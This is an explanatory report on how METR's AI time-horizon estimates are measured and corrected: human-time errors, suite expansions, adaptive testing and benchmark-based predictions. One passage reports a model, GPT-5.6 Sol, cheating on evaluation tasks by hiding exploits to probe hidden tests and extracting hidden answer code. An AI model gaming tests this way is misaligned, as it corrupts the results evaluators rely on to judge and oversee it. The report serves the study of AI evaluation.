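Overestimates and underestimates balance in the middle of the range, but the longest recorded times are too long on average because there are no even longer tasks that could have been underestimated. In this example, every recorded time of 32 hours is an overestimate. Barry thinks the recorded times for most of METR's longest tasks are probably overestimates for this reason.

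Errors in the human times also flatten the success curves, because they put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones. A flatter curve lengthens the 50% horizon of the strongest models and shortens 80% horizons, as happens with failures on very easy tasks.

### Capping and SIMEX

Barry tried two corrections. The simpler one was to treat every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This cap lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, and changed older models' horizons and the 80% horizons less. Some models still had 50% horizons above 8 hours, so their long horizons can't come only from a few greatly overestimated tasks. But the cap doesn't correct a task recorded as 6 hours that really takes 2.

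The other correction is called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). Barry added random errors to the human times and refitted the curve, repeating this 200 times for each of several amounts of added error. This showed how horizons change as the times get noisier. He then extended the trend backward to estimate what the horizons would be if the times had no errors.

For Claude Opus 4.6, his result implies that adding as much error again as the data already contain would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 57% on average. Removing the existing error should therefore divide the horizon by 1.57, which takes it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry applied the same correction to several of his alternative curves:

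| Fit for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.3 hours | 7.9 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |

The correction reduced the ratio of the highest 50% horizon to the lowest from 1.4 to less than 1.2. The shared-slope estimate barely changed, presumably because errors in the times can't flatten one model's curve separately from the others. This is another reason to prefer a shared slope.

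The agreement shouldn't make us too confident in a figure of 7 or 8 hours. All four corrections make the same assumptions about the errors and extrapolate to a situation that nobody can observe. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%, depending on the random draw. Overall, he judged that correcting for errors in the human times might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but that anything from 0 to 60% was possible. For models before Opus 4.5, the errors made little difference to the 50% horizon.

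### People who gave up

METR's human times leave out failed attempts. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, after 2 and 4 hours, and the other two give up after 6. The recorded time is then about 2.8 hours, although half the people would have needed more than 6. METR defended the omission in a January 2026 note, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. It also said that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals METR hired.

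ErnestScribbler found in November 2026 that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Barry's correction, which doesn't account for failed attempts, lowers the horizon by about 30% for the strongest models. If we simply multiply the two adjustments, they roughly cancel.

Treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact made the horizons' 95% ranges only 14% wider, because the ranges were already wide and independent errors partly average out over a whole suite. Errors in the same direction on every task don't average out, so if the recorded times were all too long, or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

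It makes sense that doubling times still moved by less than 10%. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and the trend would keep the same slope on a log scale. An error changes the doubling time only if its relative size varies with task length.

ErnestScribbler identified one such possible error, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times of long tasks are too short compared with those of short tasks, and progress has been faster than it looks. For example, if horizons grew 16-fold in a year but growth measured from the recorded times was only 8-fold, the measured doubling time would be four months and the true one three. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this and has asked METR for it.

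## Ways to restore precision for the strongest models

When a model succeeds at almost every task in a suite, the obvious remedy is to build harder tasks. These are slow and expensive to make, so evaluators have also tried choosing more carefully among existing tasks and using other data to make up for the lack of hard ones.

### What a few long tasks would add

The toy suite with tasks from 15 minutes to 16 hours could place a model with a true 64-hour horizon only within a factor of 13 in each direction. The same calculation shows how much various additions would help:

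| Added to the 70 tasks | Approximate 95% range in each direction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Factor of 13 |
| 70 more tasks of the same lengths | Factor of 6.2 |
| Ten tasks of 64 hours | Factor of 3.5 |
| Ten tasks of 128 hours | Factor of 3.0 |
| Ten tasks of 256 hours | Factor of 3.0 |
| Ten tasks each of 32, 64 and 128 hours | Factor of 2.2 |

Ten tasks at the model's horizon improve precision more than 70 shorter ones. Tasks two or four times longer than the horizon help slightly more, because the fit then has results on both sides of the horizon and can estimate the slope. Evaluators building tasks for models that don't exist yet can therefore safely make them a bit too long.

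A shared slope would reduce the factor to 2.8 without new tasks, but only if this model's curve is as steep as the others'.

### What TH1.1 changed

METR's January 2026 expansion, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, was a real test of this remedy. The additions were HCAST tasks that weren't in the original paper but later passed METR's quality checks. METR gives old and new ranges for several models, and dividing the top of each range by the bottom shows how much the extra tasks helped:

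| AI model | Top ÷ bottom of the range, original suite | Top ÷ bottom of the range, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| o3 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 | 4.3 |

Precision improved by far the most for Opus 4.5, the strongest of these models. GPT-5's range stayed as wide as before, probably because its estimated horizon rose by 55%, closer to the top of the suite.

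The improvement didn't last long. METR published TH1.1 on 29 January, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. The top of Opus 4.6's range was more than 12 times the bottom, which made the range slightly wider than Opus 4.5's on the old suite.

The expansion also made METR rely more on estimates of how long tasks take people. The number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number that people had completed while being timed fell from six to five.

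New tasks can change the trend as well as the ranges. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the doubling time of the best models' horizons changed as follows:

| Models in the trend | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which partly explains why the longest trend didn't change.)

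Horizons grow about 4.6-fold in a year if they double every 165 days, and about 6.9-fold if they double every 131 days. The doubling times differ because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for recent models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. Comparisons of growth before and after a change of suite have to allow for this difference. Retesting old models on the new tasks solves the problem, but METR couldn't always do so because developers had withdrawn some models and others needed major changes to their scaffolds.

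### The November 2026 update

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that METR had to build "much longer tasks", because most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. In March, Cotra warned that her colleagues might struggle to build them.

Kinniment and colleagues published the outcome on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, the updated suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. The scale is still human time, but the times for the longest tasks are based on estimates.

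Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, passes on the main results from The Information, a technology news site. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or about 40 hours, and the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Forty hours equals the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year, although her forecast was for results on the older suite.

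A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days METR found with TH1.1. The longer tasks therefore gave no evidence that the old suite had missed a slowdown because its tasks were too short.

The new doubling time is only as reliable as the estimated lengths of the new tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies horizons by ten in a year. If the week-long tasks really take people half as long as METR estimated, but the times for the shorter tasks that set last year's horizons are correct, then horizons grew only fivefold and the true doubling time was about five months.

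The new tasks also extend beyond 30 hours, the longest human time that Nguyen and Fithian could compare with difficulty for AI. They recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as suites add longer tasks. METR's November report includes an appendix of time horizon diagnostics.

### When every model fails

Some of METR's new tasks require judgment. In one, AI models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

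Finer grades can recover some information from tasks that every model fails. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A pass mark of "useful to METR's staff" would not have shown that progress.

The graded response model, a version of item response theory for graded results, gives each grade its own difficulty. One graded task then works a bit like several pass-or-fail tasks of increasing difficulty. It can't fully replace them, because the grades all come from the same piece of work, and a model with an unusual weakness there will do badly on all of them. Graders also have to agree on what the grades mean. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

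Cheating causes the opposite problem by producing successes that may not count. In June, METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. METR caught this model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

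Adding tasks doesn't remove this uncertainty if the same question remains unresolved for each one. In the toy suite, one extra success on a 16-hour task roughly doubles the estimate for the 64-hour model, so a reviewer's decision about a single run could affect the estimate more than all the runs on short tasks. METR also believes that scaffold prompts can influence how often a model cheats.

### Why long tasks cost so much

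Of all the work involved, timing people grows most predictably. If two people attempt every task and both succeed, timing the 70 tasks of the toy suite takes 635 hours of work. Timing the 30 additional tasks of 32, 64 and 128 hours takes 4,480 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. If the best models' horizons grow tenfold in a year, so do the hours needed to time a task at their 50% point.

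METR wants tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces, so hiring more people doesn't make an individual attempt faster. A 128-hour task takes one person more than three working weeks. Some people give up, and METR must pay for their time without getting a completion time.

Building the tasks is expensive too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, says that GPQA's cost of about $100,000 shocked many academics in 2024, and argues that benchmarks will keep getting more expensive as AI improves. A cheaper alternative is to ask people who work with the models. Anthropic asked researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. Their answer can inform a decision about safeguards, but it doesn't give the model a position on an ability scale.

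Evaluators can also save money by using large projects whose results a computer can check. Cotra mentions projects that would take people weeks or months, in which AI agents wrote a browser or a C compiler, or moved a large game to another platform. The agents' work was imperfect but better than their measured horizons would have suggested. Such projects have unusually clear specifications, and a compiler's author can test it against thousands of existing programs. A suite that relied on them for its longest tasks would probably overstate how well models do on ordinary work of the same length.

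### Choosing tasks while the test runs

Adaptive testing tries to get more precision from each run. Instead of giving every model the same tasks, the evaluator chooses each task according to how the model did on the earlier ones. Many school and professional exams work this way. The procedure needs a bank of tasks whose difficulties are already known, and then repeats four steps:

1. Start with a rough guess at the model's ability.
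2. Choose the unused task that provides the most information at that ability. If all slopes are equal, this is the task whose difficulty is closest to it.
3. Run the task and update the ability estimate.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose the first guess is a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, all slopes are 1, and the bank has plenty of tasks at every whole-number difficulty. A test might begin like this:

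| Task | Difficulty | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pass | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | Pass | 1.80 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 2 | Fail | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1 | Pass | 1.67 | 0.96 |

After four tasks, the test is choosing tasks near the model's ability, so nearly all the remaining runs will be on tasks with a success rate close to 50%. About nine tasks at 50% success would give the same standard error, 0.66, as the earlier test of 20 tasks with difficulties spread from −4 to 4, so adaptive selection can roughly halve the number of runs in this example. The reduction is a bit smaller in practice because the first few tasks will often be too easy or too hard.

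The savings can be much larger on big question sets. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann et al., 2025) combined a 2PL fit with adaptive selection and got more valid and less variable results on MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions. MMLU has thousands of questions, so an evaluator can skip nearly all of them and still find plenty at the right difficulty.

METR's suite has only 228 tasks, and those most useful for measuring a strong model are the scarcest. In the toy suite, a good selection rule would give the 64-hour model the 30 tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours. If the slope is known, these tasks contain 80% of the whole suite's information and would place the horizon within a factor of 3.2. Running all 70 tasks would improve this only to 2.8. Selection therefore saves more than half the runs, but it can't improve on 2.8. The model passes even the most informative tasks, those of 16 hours,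 77% of the time.

Most of the runs an adaptive test saves on a strong model would also be cheap. The test can skip tasks that take people a few seconds, but it would keep the long, expensive ones.

Truong and colleagues, whose adaptive test of Llama 3.1 8B did better than random question selection, also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. This could add hard questions to an exam's question bank. Creating week-long software tasks this way is much harder, because someone has to check that each task is solvable and scored correctly.

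### Predicting a horizon from other benchmarks

If a strong model has no reliable time horizon, its scores on other tests may still give a rough estimate of its ability. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates track METR's horizons closely, so forecasters have converted Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) into hours. They fit a line relating log horizon to ECI for models that have both measurements, then use it to estimate a newer model's horizon from its ECI.

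The conversion is cheap, since the scores already exist, but it is sensitive to the slope of the line. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of about 3.6 hours on TH1.1. Suppose a newer model has an ECI of 165:

| ECI points per doubling of the horizon (invented) | Predicted horizon at ECI 165 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 48 hours |
| 5 | 29 hours |
| 6 | 20 hours |

Data on older models may not distinguish well between these lines. At an ECI of 145, they predict horizons between 1.5 and 2 hours, a difference too small to detect given METR's uncertainty ranges.

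The method replaces the missing long tasks with the assumption that the old relationship between ECI and the horizon still holds. That assumption may fail, for example if developers improve their models on exam-like benchmarks faster than on long projects, so a precise ECI doesn't guarantee a precise horizon.

In one such prediction, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the ECI to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest model available on 1 September 2026. With METR's average slope, the 50% horizon would be about five times as long, or 130 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week is roughly a third of that, if it refers to 50% success and a model of similar strength. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the ECI line may already be too steep at the top.

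### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) try to predict how hard a coding task will be before any AI model has attempted it. With such predictions, benchmark designers could aim for tasks near the 50% point without paying for test runs. A single agent's run through SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average.

The method first fits a Rasch model to existing results, which gives each old task a difficulty. It then describes each task with a list of numbers. Some come from a language model's internal representation of the task. Others are grades that a language model assigns on 15 questions, such as how easy it is to verify the solution or how much specialist knowledge the task requires. The numbers are based on the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests and the surrounding code. Finally, the method fits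 a linear regression that predicts difficulty from these numbers and can be applied to new tasks.

Agents on different leaderboards rarely overlap, which makes it hard to put several benchmarks on one scale. Ge and colleagues get around this by splitting each agent's ability in two:

log-odds of success = language model's ability + scaffold's ability − difficulty

The same language model often appears on several leaderboards with different scaffolds, so it can link them even if no complete agent appears on more than one. The formula also predicts results for a new pairing of a known language model and a known scaffold, but not for a new language model, which is the case that matters most when a developer releases one.

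They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks in a computer terminal) and GSO (making programs run faster). On all four, the task descriptions predicted success on held-out tasks significantly better than each agent's average success rate did. The method works for a task that nobody has tried, whereas BRIDGE needs AI results on a task to estimate its human time.

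But they measure success as Truong and colleagues did, by checking only whether the predictions are in the right order. If every predicted difficulty on a new benchmark were one unit too low, the order and the score would stay the same. With METR's average slope, an error of one unit changes a horizon by a factor of about 3.2. Good scores on this measure therefore support using the method to sort candidate tasks, but provide little evidence about whether it could set the top of a time horizon scale.

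As in BRIDGE, regression also pulls the predictions toward the average. If the descriptions explain half of the variation in difficulty, a task 3 units harder than average would get a predicted difficulty only about 1.5 units above average. An evaluator who trusted these predictions would underestimate the ability of a model that passed several such tasks. The errors would be largest for the hardest tasks, the ones the evaluator needs.

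### Do the predicted horizons hold in real work?

Naam's main argument is that horizons predicted from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do inside the companies that build it. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on research tasks that their own employees gave to AI. His ratios imply approximately these 80% horizons:

| Source | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Google's internal data | 9 minutes |
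| OpenAI's internal data | 12 minutes |
| Predicted from the ECI for the companies' own models | 6 to 7 hours |
| Predicted from the ECI for the strongest model on 1 September | 26.7 hours |

For the companies' own models, the predictions are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

OpenAI's own report supports the claim that there is a gap. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas a model with a 40-hour horizon and METR's average slope should pass about 90% of three-hour tasks. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

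Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own work tasks met its standard for employees. The six included the two models that top the ECI.

But the factor of 33 depends heavily on the 80% threshold. If OpenAI's agents succeed 46% of the time at about three hours and 80% of the time at 12 minutes, their 50% horizon is about two hours. The ECI prediction for the same models' 50% horizon would be about 32 hours, so the gap at that threshold is a factor of about 15.

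Impossible tasks could explain part of what remains. An employee may ask for something that nobody, including a more capable model, could do with the available information. (Critics raised this objection with Naam, and also suggested that the ECI may be a poor measure for the purpose and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.) With METR's average slope, the 80% horizon falls by a factor of five if 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible. If 20% are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon.

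Human time depends on how well the person knows the code, and this may matter even more. The newcomers in METR's comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers, and OpenAI's time estimates presumably describe someone who knows the company's code. A task that takes that person three hours could take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's scale would pass 44% to 70% of such tasks, a range that includes OpenAI's 46%.

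Naam's comparison therefore tests together the assumptions that the ECI predicts METR's horizons and that those horizons carry over to research inside AI companies. The company data give good reason to doubt that the horizons carry over, at least if we take the hours literally. Only more long tasks in METR's suite could show whether the ECI fails to predict the horizons.

He also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the benchmarks imply, based on the growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks suggest faster progress. Its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Assuming METR's average slope, the horizon more than tripled in those seven months, doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's 3.6 months. Employees may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents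 improved, which would hide some of the progress.
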